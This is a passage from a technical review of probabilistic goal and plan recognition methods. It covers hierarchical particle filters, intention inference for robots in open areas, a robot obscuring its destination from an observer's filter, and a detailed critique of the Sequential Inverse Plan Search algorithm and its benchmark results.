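Bui and colleagues first tested the method on simulated walks through the eight-room building. They set the policies' probabilities by hand, and the simulated sensor could report a cell next to the true one. To measure precision, they ran each filter 50 times and took the standard deviation of its estimated probabilities for the top-level policies. This measures how much random sampling affects the answer, but not how often the answer is right.

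The standard deviation was about $0.26/\sqrt{N}$ for an ordinary particle filter and $0.055/\sqrt{N}$ for the one with exact policies. To reach a standard deviation of 0.01, the ordinary filter would need 676 particles and the one with exact policies about 30. Because each particle takes longer to update with exact policies, the reduction in computing time is smaller, about eightfold.

The second test used real video from six fixed cameras with overlapping views of a corridor, a computer vision laboratory and two offices. The tracking software reported a person's position about twice a second, but the positions were unreliable because the images were noisy and objects sometimes blocked the view. Bui and colleagues divided the space into seven regions, including the areas around a printer and two servers. The bottom level had policies for each region, such as using the Linux server or just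 walking past it. At the middle level, three policies covered the corridor and offices, and one covered the whole laboratory. The top level had two policies, one for leaving by the left end of the corridor and one for leaving by the right.

The filter with exact policies needed about a fifth of the ordinary filter's computing time to reach the same precision, and it processed the camera data in real time on two 1-gigahertz machines. Bui and colleagues show this system's output for two people but don't report its particle count or how often its guesses were correct.

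The probability that the first person would leave by the left entrance rose as they walked that way, then stayed flat while they were in the laboratory, because the room had only one middle-level policy and so their actions there gave no evidence about the exit. The probability fell when they came out and turned right into an office, and approached 1 when they left the office and turned left. At the Linux server, "using" and "passing" started out equally likely, and "using" became more likely as the person stayed there. The program also recognised that the second person was just walking around the laboratory.

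In these traces, the filter's estimates shift at sensible moments, including when the evidence briefly and misleadingly points to the office. But the traces cover only two walks, so they give little indication of how often the filter would be wrong.

### Memory, teamwork and the wrong bus

In the original method, a policy selects each action from the current state alone. It therefore cannot represent someone who visits the printer, then the server, and then leaves, unless the state records which visits have happened. *A General Model for Online Probabilistic Plan Recognition* (Bui, 2003) gives each policy an internal memory that it can update as it runs, and adapts the same kind of filter to these policies.

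Saria and Mahadevan (2004), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition in Multiagent Systems*, extended the hierarchy to teams. Above a chosen level, the team follows joint policies, such as passing a ball between two players. Below it, each member follows their own, such as running to where the ball will land. Depending on the rule used, the team chooses its next joint activity when everyone has finished or as soon as anyone has, which interrupts the rest. The work per particle grows in proportion to the number of team members under the first rule, and can grow slightly faster under the second. They tested the filter on a small simulation of two people in a laboratory, followed for fifteen steps. With 500 particles, it produced probabilities similar to those from an exact calculation.

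*Learning and Inferring Transportation Routines* (Liao, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) applies the approach to outdoor travel. Its program tracks a traveller by GPS and learns their usual destinations and routes from unlabelled past recordings. The top level of its hierarchy records whether the traveller is behaving normally. The middle level contains the destination and the current segment of the trip, such as a bus ride between two stops. The bottom level contains the means of transport, speed and location. The destination can change only when the traveller reaches it, and the program then picks the next one using learned probabilities.

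At the bottom level, each particle contains a sampled means of transport, a speed, a choice of street at the next junction and a guess about which street the latest GPS reading belongs to. A Kalman filter computes the position along the street. This is the standard exact method for tracking something whose motion and measurements are linear with bell-curve errors. It stores only a mean and a variance for the position. At each reading, it predicts the new position, then moves the prediction towards the reading by an amount that depends on how uncertain each is.

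To notice errors, the program compares the traveller's routine with a description of someone who has no routine. If the behaviour is new, the program treats the destination and trip segment as "unknown" and uses general probabilities for turning at junctions and changing transport. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a traveller gets off the bus at a certain stop 95 per cent of the time according to their routine, but 50 per cent of the time according to the general probabilities. Staying on the bus is ten times as probable if the behaviour is new (0.5 against 0.05). If the probability of new behaviour was 2 per cent before the stop, staying on raises it to 17 per cent, and another event with the same ratio would raise it to 67 per cent.

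Liao, Fox and Kautz (2004), in an earlier paper with the same title, describe the same comparison as tracking a person with a trained and an untrained model side by side. They report that this method recognised unfamiliar activities. The work led to an application called Opportunity Knocks, which helps people with cognitive impairments use public transport. Unlike the hierarchy for the building, the "unknown" option allows for a goal that isn't on the list. With it, the application can detect that something may be wrong, but it can't infer where the traveller now wants to go.

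### A destination anywhere in an open area

The building had two or four exits, but a robot crossing an open field could be heading anywhere, so an observer can't keep a table of destinations. *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference* (Wang, Guralnik and Dixon, 2025) describes the robot's intention with three quantities: the centre $c$ of a circular goal region, its radius $r$, and the time $T$ by which the robot should be inside. Each particle is one such triple. The program draws the initial triples uniformly from the allowed ranges.

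To connect an intention to movement, the observer assumes a simple rule. At position $x$, the robot's velocity is

$$\dot x = -\lambda\,(x - c) + d, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{\frac{2\bar d}{r},\; \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{2R}{r}\right\},$$

where $d$ is an unknown disturbance no larger than $\bar d$, and $R$ is the radius of the whole area. The robot heads straight for the centre and slows down as it gets closer. The choice of $\lambda$ guarantees that a robot starting within a distance $R$ of the centre reaches the region by time $T$ and stays there. Without disturbances it would be within $r/2$ of the centre by then, and the disturbances can add at most another $r/2$.

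This rule limits what an observer can learn from the movement, because radius and arrival time affect the velocity only through $\lambda$. If $R$ is 50 metres and $\bar d$ is 0.2 metres per second, a robot aiming for a 4-metre region within 20 seconds moves exactly like one aiming for a 5-metre region with the same centre within 18.6 seconds.

Given a triple, the motion is linear, so each particle can track the robot's position with its own Kalman filter. Let $\hat x_k^-$ be the position that the particle predicts at step $k$, $P_k^-$ the variance of that prediction, $y_k$ the observed position and $\Delta$ the variance of the observation error. The corrected position is

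$$\hat x_k = \hat x_k^- + K_k\,(y_k - \hat x_k^-), \qquad K_k = \frac{P_k^-}{P_k^- + \Delta}.$$

In the weight update, Wang and colleagues take the probability of the observation from a bell curve centred on the corrected position:

$$w_k^i \propto w_{k-1}^i \; p(y_k \mid \hat x_k^i).$$

The usual weight for such a filter uses the predicted position instead, with variance $P_k^- + \Delta$. The two weights differ because the correction has already moved each particle's estimate towards the observation. Suppose a particle's prediction is 2 metres off, and $P_k^-$ and $\Delta$ are both 1. The usual formula would multiply its weight by $e^{-1} = 0.37$ relative to a particle with a perfect prediction. After the correction, the estimate is only 1 metre off, and the factor is $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$. In general, using the corrected estimate multiplies the logarithm of the usual factor by $1 - K_k$, so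 the weights respond less to evidence than they would under Bayes' rule. That may help on a garden path, but the weights don't converge to the exact posterior, however many particles there are.

Here the program samples the goal and computes the position exactly, the reverse of what it did in the building, so the true goal can again drop out of the sample. Wang and colleagues point out that a particle's intention never changes, so the filter needs many particles.

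Their resampling rule can bring back goals that were dropped earlier. When the effective sample size falls below a threshold $N_0$, the program keeps the $N_0$ particles with the highest weights and copies each in proportion to its weight, rounding the number of copies down. It fills the remaining places with new particles at random positions. Unlike Metropolis-Hastings rejuvenation, the rule has no acceptance test, so a new particle gets the same weight as a copy of the best old one, even if earlier observations would have ruled it out. The rule is also harsher than the resampling methods in the last section, because it always drops a goal outside the top $N_0$, and that goal can return only if a random draw lands near it.

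### When the average is nobody's goal

The observer may want a single answer, but choosing the particle with the highest weight or averaging the particles' goals can mislead. Suppose three particles have almost equal weights, and their goal regions, each 5 metres in radius, are centred on the corners of a triangle with 60-metre sides. The particle with the highest weight has only a little over one chance in three of being right. The weighted average of the three centres is near the middle of the triangle, almost 35 metres from each centre and outside all three goal regions.

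The problem doesn't come up in the maze, where the program adds up the weights for each gem and never averages the gems' positions. Wang and colleagues solve it for open space by replacing each particle with a bell curve around its intention and taking a weighted average of the curves instead of the points. In the example, the result has three separate peaks and almost nothing in the middle. They also test a version that includes only the particles with the highest weights, with the number of particles set by the effective sample size.

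They measure the observer's progress with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a narrow distribution around the true intention and the observer's estimate. The divergence is zero when the two match and grows as the estimate gives less probability to the truth. They prove an easily computed lower bound on this divergence. Such a bound can guarantee that the observer is still at least a certain distance from the truth, but not that the observer will ever find it.

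In 100 simulated runs with 1,200 particles, the robot started at least 10 metres from its goal and had at least 20 seconds to get there. The divergence fell below the chosen threshold after 3.28 seconds on average, with a spread of 2.28 seconds. The reduced version's final estimates were off by an average of 0.225 metres for the centre, 0.264 metres for the radius and 0.729 seconds for the arrival time. The full version's errors were larger by at most a hundredth of a metre or second, far less than the variation between runs.

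These results are good, but the conditions were favourable because the simulated robot moved by the same rule that the observer assumed. Wang and colleagues don't explain how the filter distinguished radius from arrival time, given that different pairs can produce the same motion. They also don't compare the filter with an ordinary particle filter, so the runs don't show how many particles the Kalman filters saved.

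### Hiding the destination

A robot that heads straight for its goal reveals that goal to an observer. In *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026), Wang, Guralnik and Dixon ask how the robot could keep an observer with this filter uncertain about the goal while still arriving on time and staying close to a set path.

The method relies on the particles' estimates of the robot's current position. At each step, the robot finds the point that minimises the greatest distance to any of these estimates, which is roughly their centre. An observation near that point is not very far from any particle's estimate, which limits how much it can change the weights. The robot then combines a movement towards this point with a movement towards the next point on its path. The more room it has around the path, the more it can move towards the centre of the estimates.

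Wang and colleagues prove that, as long as the observer is still far enough from the truth, there is always a movement that prevents a large loss of privacy in the next step with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The probability that privacy holds for all $H$ steps is at least $(1-\delta)^H$. This is demanding over a long trip, since 95 per cent confidence over 750 steps requires $\delta$ to be below 0.007 per cent. The proof also doesn't account for the path, and a robot that has to stay close to it may not be able to make the required movement.

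The simulation shows this conflict. The robot had 75 seconds to cover about 53 metres to a region with a radius of 5 metres, and it chose a new movement every tenth of a second. The observer had 2,000 particles and resampled when the effective sample size fell below 500. When the two aims were incompatible, one version of the robot put privacy first and the other put the path first. The privacy-first version spent 7.0 per cent of the time below the privacy threshold and 5.5 per cent outside the permitted distance from the path. The path-first version always stayed within that distance but spent 8.2 per cent of the time below the privacy threshold. Putting privacy first therefore gained about 0.9 seconds of privacy but spent about 4.1 seconds more outside the permitted distance. There are no figures for a robot that does not try to hide, so the total benefit of hiding is unclear.

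The observer in this test is also rather easy to fool, because it always assumes that the robot is heading straight for its goal, and it has no particles for a robot trying to mislead it. It also adds few good new guesses. Rounding down leaves room for fewer than 500 new particles, and perhaps 250 in a typical round. If the goal is somewhere in a circle of radius 55 metres, about two of those 250 would land within 5 metres of the true centre. The program also draws their estimates of the robot's current position at random, so even a particle with the right goal may lose nearly all its weight at the next observation.

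The robot has to know the observer's particles. Wang and colleagues treat the observer as a stand-in for the general risk of being found out, and leave open how a real robot would learn what an observer believes. They also don't address how fast the filter converges on the true goal, which determines how long any robot could hide its goal from the filter.

### What the observer has to know beforehand

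The observer in the building needs a library of policies, with the probability of every choice and every ending. Bui and colleagues set these by hand in their simulation, and Liao and colleagues learned theirs from a traveller's past trips. In either case, the observer can only recognise destinations that are in the library, and misses evidence if the library is too coarse, as happened with the single policy for the laboratory.

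In the open field, the observer must know how the robot moves towards a destination but doesn't need a list of possible destinations. Wang and colleagues' rule of motion doesn't account for obstacles, so a detour around a wall would lower the probability their filter assigns to the true goal. They note that the filter could in principle use a different rule.

Both approaches have trouble with the maze. Someone who wants the blue gem may have to walk away from it to fetch a key, and under the rule of motion each of those steps would count as evidence against blue. A library could include the trip to the key, but new policies would have to be written or learned for every new arrangement of walls, doors and keys, unless the program can find plans itself by searching.

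## Sequential Inverse Plan Search: the agent model and the algorithm

Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), introduced by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in 2020, finds plans by search, so it needs no library of policies. It can work in any maze written in PDDL. Each particle contains a goal and a simulated agent pursuing it. The agent plans only a short way ahead, acts on that partial plan, and then plans again. An observer using this model can make sense of someone who walks past a key and later has to come back for it.

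### An agent that plans a little at a time

Before each action, the simulated agent checks whether its plan covers the current step and state. If it does, the agent carries out the planned action. If the plan has run out or doesn't cover the current state, the agent searches for further steps from that state and adds them to the plan. The agent never departs from its plan, so all the randomness in its behaviour comes from the planning, whereas a Boltzmann-rational agent is random in its choice of individual actions.

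For each search, the program draws the search budget $\eta$ from a negative binomial distribution:

$$P(\eta) = \binom{\eta + r - 1}{\eta}\, q^{\eta}\, (1-q)^r.$$

After examining each state, the person carries on with probability $q$ and otherwise considers giving up. They stop the $r$th time they consider it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use $r = 2$ and $q = 0.95$, which gives a mean budget of $rq/(1-q) = 38$ states. The most likely budgets are 18 and 19, about one in ten is below 10, and about 3 per cent are above 100. With $r = 1$ the most likely budget would be zero, which would make very short plans too common.

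The search itself is a variant of A*, a standard planning method. A* keeps a list, called the frontier, of the states it has reached but not yet examined. For each state $s$ on the frontier, it adds the cost $c(s)$ of getting there to the heuristic estimate $h(s,g)$ of the cost that remains. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest total, $f(s,g) = c(s) + h(s,g)$, and puts the states one action away from it on the frontier. In SIPS the choice is random:

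$$P_{\text{expand}}(s) \propto \exp\big(-f(s,g)/\gamma\big).$$

The parameter $\gamma$ controls the noise, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set it to 0.1. If the search reaches the goal, it returns a complete plan. If the budget runs out first, the search returns the path to the last state it selected.

A small invented maze illustrates such plans. The person has just picked up a key in a corridor that runs from west to east. Two locked doors are three and seven squares east of the person, and the blue gem is nine squares east. Just before the second door, a side passage leads twelve squares north to the yellow gem. A second key lies four squares west of the person, where the corridor ends. Each key opens one door, so reaching the blue gem requires both keys and reaching the yellow gem requires only one.

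The best plan for the blue gem is to fetch the second key first, which takes 21 actions in all. But the heuristic is the Manhattan distance, which ignores doors, so the search looks east first:

| Order | State examined | Cost so far | Estimated distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting square | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | One square east | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | Two squares east, at the first door | 2 | 7 | 9 |
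| 4 | Same square, first door unlocked | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 5 | Three squares east, in the doorway | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 | Four squares east | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 | Five squares east | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 8 | Six squares east, at the second door | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 | One square west of the start | 1 | 10 | 11 |

With a budget of eight, the search returns a seven-action plan that uses up the only key and ends at a locked door. With a budget of nine, the last state selected is one square to the west, so the plan is a single step west, in the opposite direction. A budget of about forty is enough to find the best plan. Over all budgets, about a quarter of the searches for the blue gem begin by going east. Almost all the searches for the yellow gem do, because the agent can reach it with one key.

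The noise parameter has little effect here. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the search is about 22,000 times as likely to expand a given state next as one whose total is higher by one, so it is nearly ordinary A* with ties broken at random. Most of the variety in the plans comes from the search budgets.

### Objections to the agent model

One reviewer of the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worried that the randomised search could loop and fail. The documentation of SymbolicPlanners.jl, a planning library, suggests that this is not a serious problem. Its version samples from the whole frontier, so a poor choice delays better states without discarding them, and the search stops when the budget runs out. Returning the last state selected is harder to defend, since one extra state can reverse a plan's direction, as in the table. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues justify the rule by saying that this state probably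 has a low total cost, which holds if the heuristic is informative and the noise is low.

Other reviewers questioned whether people are limited in this way. Memory might limit a person's planning before patience does. Someone who knows a building well can also choose good actions one at a time without any search, because they have learned which way to go. The model is more plausible for a maze that the person has never seen. It does separate two limitations that are easy to confuse, using a poor heuristic to represent misjudging distances and a small budget to represent stopping thinking early.

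SIPS draws a new budget from the same distribution for every search, so a particle cannot represent that a particular person is hasty, however many short plans they seem to have made. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) address this in a different kind of model by treating the limit on computation as a hidden variable. They infer it together with the goals from the behaviour of people or programs with differing limits.

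### The algorithm, line by line

The printed pseudocode has a main loop and a separate procedure for rejuvenation. The main loop works as follows:

1. Lines 3 to 5 give every particle a weight of 1, the known starting state, an empty plan and a goal drawn from the prior.
2. Line 7 begins the pass for each new observation by checking the effective sample size. If it is below the threshold, line 8 resamples the particles and line 9 rejuvenates them.
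3. Line 12 carries out the action that each simulated person chose in the previous pass, which gives their new state.
4. Line 13 extends the plan if it does not cover this step, and line 14 reads the next action from it.
5. Line 15 multiplies the particle's weight by $P(o_\tau \mid s_\tau)$, the probability of the observation given the simulated state.
6. After the last observation, lines 18 and 19 normalise the weights and return each particle's goal with its weight.

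The agent's initial action is to do nothing, so the first observation only confirms its starting position. The second observation is the first that can help distinguish between possible goals.

Anyone programming SIPS from the pseudocode has to fill in two details. The program must reset the weights to a common value after resampling, or it will count the same evidence twice, in the number of copies of each particle and in their weights. Lines 8 and 9 refer to the states up to step $\tau$, but line 12 has not yet computed the state at $\tau$. They should refer to the states up to step $\tau-1$. Otherwise, the newest observation would affect both the rejuvenation and the weight.

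The order of the lines also makes rejuvenation come one observation late. When the person does something surprising, the program first reports an estimate from the old particles, then resamples and rejuvenates only at the start of the next pass.

### Why extending plans saves work

Line 13 takes the most computation when it calls the planner, but it usually does nothing because the plan already covers the step. Suppose a particle has a budget of 8 for its first search in the corridor and 45 for its second. The first plan takes the person to the second door in seven actions. The second search finds a complete route back to the other key and on to the blue gem, which takes another 26 actions. Over these 33 steps, the program calls the planner twice and examines fewer than 50 states for this particle.

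The algorithm does the most planning at the first step, when every particle has an empty plan and needs a search. After that, plans run out at different times because their lengths differ, so only a few particles need the planner at any step.

The saving depends on the assumption that people plan as they go. If the model assumed that they worked out the whole route before moving, every particle would need a complete plan at the start.

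### When a guess and the observations diverge

Each particle moves its simulated person according to its own plan, not the observations. If the real person turns left and the simulated one turns right, the simulation continues from the wrong place. The rule about unexpected states does not correct this in a maze where actions always have the same effect, because the simulated person always ends up where they planned to be and replans only when the plan runs out. The rule applies where actions can fail, for example where a hand may drop a block.

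If a particle had to match every observation exactly, one wrong step would reduce its weight to zero for good. SIPS avoids this by assuming that the reports contain errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each number in the state, such as the person's horizontal position, and assume that each true-or-false fact is wrong with probability 0.05. Compared with a perfect match, a particle that is $d$ squares away from the observed position therefore has its weight multiplied by

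$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right) = e^{-8d^2}.$$

A position error of one square divides a particle's weight by about 3,000, and an error of one diagonal square divides it by about 9 million. Each wrong fact, such as whether a door is open, divides it by 19. Because only relative weights matter, a particle with a small error can still have the highest weight if all the others are further off.

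The penalties can be harsh even when plans differ only trivially. In an open room, going east and then north leads to the same square as going north and then east. But halfway through, the two routes are a diagonal square apart, so a particle with the right goal that chose the other order loses a factor of 9 million in weight.

### How many plans go to waste

Lines 12 to 14 do not use the new observation. The program draws a plan from the model of the person, commits the particle to it, and only afterwards checks the plan against the observations. This is the bootstrap filter, with the added difficulty that one draw may fix the next twenty actions.

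Suppose the person in the corridor wants the blue gem but doesn't realize they need the second key. They walk east, unlock the first door, reach the second, and turn back. About three quarters of the blue particles go west at once, because their searches ran long enough to reveal the problem or happened to stop on that side. These particles have the right goal, but after one step they are two squares from the person, and their weights fall by a factor of $e^{32}$, or about 80 trillion. About one blue particle in nine follows the person all the way to the second door. About one in eighty of all the blue particles also turns back there when the person does, which is possible only if a plan happened to end at that point. With thirty blue particles, the chance that at least one does so is about one in three.

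In their 2024 study of people spelling words with lettered blocks, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this waste by not sampling plans. For each goal, a deterministic search estimates the cost of the best route through each available action, and the Boltzmann formula converts these costs into probabilities. Each particle therefore assigns a nonzero probability to whatever the person does next. The search reuses its estimates from the previous step instead of starting again. Two particles with the same goal have the same estimates, so the program merges them. The drawback is that the randomness is again in the individual actions rather than in the planning, so the model no longer represents a person with a hidden plan that ends at a particular door.

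### A new goal

SIPS repairs its particles with two kinds of Metropolis-Hastings move. For each particle, it chooses a goal move with probability $p_g$ (0.25 in the maze examples) and a replanning move otherwise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues intend the goal move to bring back goals that resampling has removed.

The goal move looks at the last observed state $o_\tau$ and favours goals that the heuristic puts close to it:

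$$Q_{\text{goal}}(g') \propto \exp\big(-h(o_\tau, g')\big).$$

The pseudocode omits the minus sign. As written, it would favour the most distant goals, but the text shows that the minus sign is intended. The program then simulates a new person with goal $g'$ from the beginning, with new budgets, plans, actions and states.

Because the new plans come from the model itself, their probabilities cancel in the Metropolis-Hastings ratio, as before. If $z$ stands for everything in the particle except its goal, and $o$ for the whole record of observations, the acceptance probability is

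$$\alpha_{\text{goal}} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{P(g')}{P(g)} \cdot \frac{Q_{\text{goal}}(g)}{Q_{\text{goal}}(g')} \cdot \frac{P(o \mid z')}{P(o \mid z)}\right).$$

The pseudocode contains the second and third fractions but not the first. Omitting it is correct if all goals have the same prior probability, as they do in the paper's experiments. With any other prior, the estimates from a program that followed the pseudocode would gradually drift away from the posterior.

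Suppose the person in the corridor has just taken one step back from the second door. In a yellow particle, the simulated person turned north into the side passage instead, so their position is one square off diagonally. The blue gem is now 4 squares away and the yellow gem 13, so the program nearly always proposes blue. The second fraction corrects for this bias and equals $e^{-13}/e^{-4} = e^{-9}$. If the new simulation fits the whole walk, the third fraction is $e^{16}$, the product is $e^7$, and the program accepts the proposal. But only about one blue simulation in eighty fits the whole walk. If the simulated person in the new blue simulation also turns north, the observations fit no better than before, and the program accepts the proposal with a probability of about 1 in 8,000.

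Distance can also be a poor guide to the goal when someone is fetching a key. If the yellow gem were nine squares nearer than the blue one, the program would propose blue only about once in 8,100 attempts. The printed formula has no parameter to reduce the effect of distance.

### A new plan from the point where the guess went wrong

The replanning move keeps the goal and tries to correct the plan. SIPS compares the simulated states with the observations and draws a time $t_*$ close to the point where they diverge. It then proposes a new sequence of plans from that time onwards, using the observations as a guide. No other step in SIPS uses the observations to propose plans.

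Write $z_{\text{old}}$ for the stretch from $t_*$ onwards that the program wants to replace, $z_{\text{new}}$ for its replacement, and $z_{\text{early}}$ for everything before it. The goal and the early part stay the same, so their probabilities cancel. What remains is

$$\alpha_{\text{replan}} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{P(z_{\text{new}} \mid z_{\text{early}}, g)}{P(z_{\text{old}} \mid z_{\text{early}}, g)} \cdot \frac{Q_{\text{plan}}(z_{\text{old}} \mid o)}{Q_{\text{plan}}(z_{\text{new}} \mid o)} \cdot \frac{Q_{\text{time}}(t_* \mid z', o)}{Q_{\text{time}}(t_* \mid z, o)} \cdot \frac{P(o \mid z')}{P(o \mid z)}\right),$$

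where $z$ and $z'$ are the complete histories before and after the change. The first fraction compares how likely someone with this goal would be to make each plan. The next corrects for a proposal that favours plans matching the observations. The fraction with $Q_{\text{time}}$ is there because the reverse move would have to pick the same time. Once the route is repaired, nothing marks that time as the point of divergence, so the reverse choice is usually less likely.

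The pseudocode leaves out the first fraction, and a uniform prior does not justify the omission here. Suppose a yellow particle's plan ended at the second door and was then extended north. A replacement that turns back west fits the latest observation and multiplies the last fraction by $e^{16}$. But when the goal is the yellow gem, the square to the west has a total cost two higher than the square to the north, so the search is $e^{20}$ times less likely to select it. If the two proposal fractions are about 1, the correct acceptance probability is at most $e^{-4}$, or 2 per cent. A program that followed the printed formula would accept the replacement every time, so yellow particles could fit the step west without being penalized for how unlikely it is under their goal.

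In the agent model, the simulated person makes a new plan only when the old one has run out. In a maze without surprises, the probability of changing plans halfway through is therefore zero, so if the divergence lies in the middle of a plan, the program must go back to the start of that plan and redraw it.

One of the paper's reviewers complained that the pseudocode uses $Q$ for several distributions and does not explain the replanning ratio. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the moves as necessary for the backtracking walks but hard to tune.

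### What Gen computes

The abbreviations in the pseudocode matter less than they might, because the published program, Plinf.jl, does not calculate the ratios from those lines. Plinf.jl is built on Gen, a probabilistic programming system. The user writes an ordinary program that makes random choices, and Gen treats it as a probability distribution over the program's possible runs.

*Automating Involutive MCMC using Probabilistic and Differentiable Programming* (Cusumano-Towner, Lew and Mansinghka, 2020) describes the part of Gen that handles the moves. As a program runs, Gen can record each random choice under its own name, in a record called a trace, and sum the choices' log probabilities. Gen finds the probability of a given trace by rerunning the program with the recorded values instead of new draws. If the program reaches a choice that is not in the trace, or leaves a recorded choice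 unused, the probability is zero. This suits hidden plans because one history may contain two searches and another five.

For a move, the user writes three programs. One describes the model, one draws the extra random choices $y$ that the move needs, and one turns the old particle and the extra choices into a new pair, $(x', y')$. The last must be an involution, which means that applying it twice gives back the original pair. Swapping two things is the simplest example. In a replanning move, $y$ holds the time $t_*$ and the new stretch of plan. The involution puts the new stretch into the particle and the old one into $y'$, so a second swap would undo the first. Gen then accepts the new particle with probability

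$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\; \frac{p(x')\, q_{x'}(y')}{p(x)\, q_x(y)} \cdot |J|\right).$$

Here $p$ is the joint probability of a particle and the observations, and $q_x(y)$ is the probability of drawing $y$ when the particle is $x$. The factor $|J|$ corrects for the stretching or squeezing of continuous quantities. It equals 1 here because goals, budgets and plans are discrete.

With the swap written in, $p(x')/p(x)$ includes the ratio of plan probabilities missing from the pseudocode, and any difference in the priors and the fit to the observations. The ratio of the $q$ terms includes the corrections for the time and the plan. Gen can also detect some mistakes in how a user specifies a move, but it cannot choose a good proposal, and a badly designed one will still be rejected almost every time.

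A reviewer doubted that SIPS needs a system like this, because a programmer could compute the particles' weights by hand. That is feasible in the main loop, where the weight is only the probability of an observation, but much harder in the replanning move, whose ratio involves every random choice in two stretches of planning and in the proposal. If the programmer leaves out a term there, the program gives wrong probabilities without an error message.

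### One particle on the way back for a key

In the maze that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use to illustrate backtracking, the person unlocks a door, then turns back at about the seventeenth step to fetch the second key. The filter has thirty particles for each gem and uses both moves. The probability of the yellow gem rises when the person takes the first key and again when they open the door. When they turn back, blue becomes more probable than yellow.

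Events in the invented corridor follow the same order, and the example is simple enough that a single particle can be traced through it. Each gem has thirty particles, and the one traced here has the blue gem as its goal. The program draws a budget of 11 for its first search. The last state the search selects is one square up the side passage, so the plan is to walk to the second door, unlocking the first on the way, then take one step north.

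The particle matches the person exactly for seven actions, during which the program does no further planning for it. Most of the other blue particles have gone west. With very many particles, the probability of blue would fall from 50 per cent to about 20 after the first step east and to about 10 by the time the person reached the second door. The observer is right to favour yellow, because someone who wanted blue would probably have gone for the second key.

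At the eighth action, the person turns back, but the simulated person steps north. They are now a diagonal square apart, so the particle's weight falls by a factor of $e^{16}$. The yellow particles also went north, so their weights fall by the same factor. If no particle turned back immediately, all the leading particles are equally wrong, so their relative weights don't change and the probability of blue stays low.

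The blue particle's plan runs out. The program draws a search budget of 45, which is enough to find that the way to the blue gem leads back to the second key. At the ninth action, the simulated person returns to the corridor, two squares behind the real person, and the particle's weight is divided by $e^{32}$. The yellow particles have continued up the passage, two squares too far east and two too far north, so their weights are divided by $e^{64}$. The blue particle now outweighs them by a factor of about 80 trillion, although it has not matched either of the last two observations. If the model did not assume errors in the reports, the blue particle's weight would have been zero since the eighth action.

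If it is the only particle to have turned back, the effective sample size is now close to 1. At the start of the next pass, the program resamples, fills the collection with copies of this particle, and tries a move on each copy. About three quarters of the copies get a replanning move. The mistake is in the first plan, so the program has to redraw that plan from the starting square. A new history fits every observation if its first search stops at the second door and its next search leads back to the key. Its advantage of $e^{48}$ over the old history will normally outweigh the other terms in the ratio. If the program fails to find such a history for a copy, that copy stays two squares behind and loses nearly all its weight at the next observation if another copy has caught up.

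## How Sequential Inverse Plan Search performed in tests

The corridor example shows how a single particle can recover when a person turns back for a key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on four planning domains and compared it with two other methods, measuring how often it finds the right goal and how long it takes.

In Taxi, a taxi must carry a passenger between two places on a small grid, with three possible goals and 125 states. Doors, Keys & Gems is the maze with three gems and about 100,000 states. In Block Words, someone stacks lettered blocks into a tower that spells one of five English words, again with about 100,000 states. In Intrusion Detection, a hacker attacks up to ten servers. There are 20 possible goals, each a set of attacks such as vandalism or data theft, and about 10³⁰ states.

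For each domain, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prepared optimal and non-optimal action sequences. They generated the non-optimal ones with SIPS's own agent model, using the same search budgets and search noise that SIPS assumes when it infers a goal. SIPS had ten particles per goal, so 30 in the maze and 200 in Intrusion Detection. The researchers switched off rejuvenation because it was hard to tune and the extra planning slowed the program.

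### The rival methods

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning models the person as a Boltzmann-rational agent and enumerates the goals. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, discounted by a tenth for each step of delay. The larger domains have too many states for full value iteration, so the plain version updates the values of randomly chosen states, up to 250,000 times. An "oracle" version updates only states that occur in the test sequences. A real observer could not know these in advance, so the oracle mainly shows how well the method would work if computing the values were easy.

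Plan recognition as planning compares the person's actions with the cheapest ways of reaching each goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, run an ordinary planner twice for each goal $g$. One run finds $c(g,o)$, the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions $o$. The other finds $c(g,\bar o)$, the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The likelihood of the observations depends on the difference:

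$$\frac{P(o \mid g)}{P(\bar o \mid g)} = \exp\big(-\beta\,[\,c(g,o) - c(g,\bar o)\,]\big).$$

The method needs no library of plans, and *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) still takes it as a starting point. But two planner calls per goal after every observation are a lot for online use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a cheaper version, which computes the best plan for each goal once at the start and then makes one new plan per goal at each step:

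$$P(g \mid o_{1:t}) \approx \frac{\exp\big(-\beta\,(|p_t^g| - |p_*^g|)\big)}{\sum_{g'} \exp\big(-\beta\,(|p_t^{g'}| - |p_*^{g'}|)\big)}.$$

Here $|p_*^g|$ is the length of the best plan from the start, and $|p_t^g|$ is the length of the best plan that begins with the actions seen so far. The difference is the number of actions the person would have wasted if $g$ were the goal.

*Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) shows that a simpler formula, which measures extra cost against the best plan, gives almost the same results as the 2010 formula. The two disagree only if every lowest-cost plan for a goal includes the observed actions. Suppose one gem is due north, another is to the north-east, and the person can't move diagonally. A step north adds no extra cost for either gem, so the simpler formula treats them alike. The 2010 formula favors the gem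 due north, because some of the lowest-cost plans for the other gem start with a step east.

### Accuracy and running time

The table shows results for the non-optimal sequences. Each cell gives the share of sequences in which the method ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter point, and the average computing time per step, including start-up.

| Domain | Goals | SIPS | Inverse reinforcement learning, plain | Inverse reinforcement learning, oracle | Plan recognition as planning |
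|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.3 s | 92%, 0.16 s | 79%, 0.15 s | 100%, 7.7 s |
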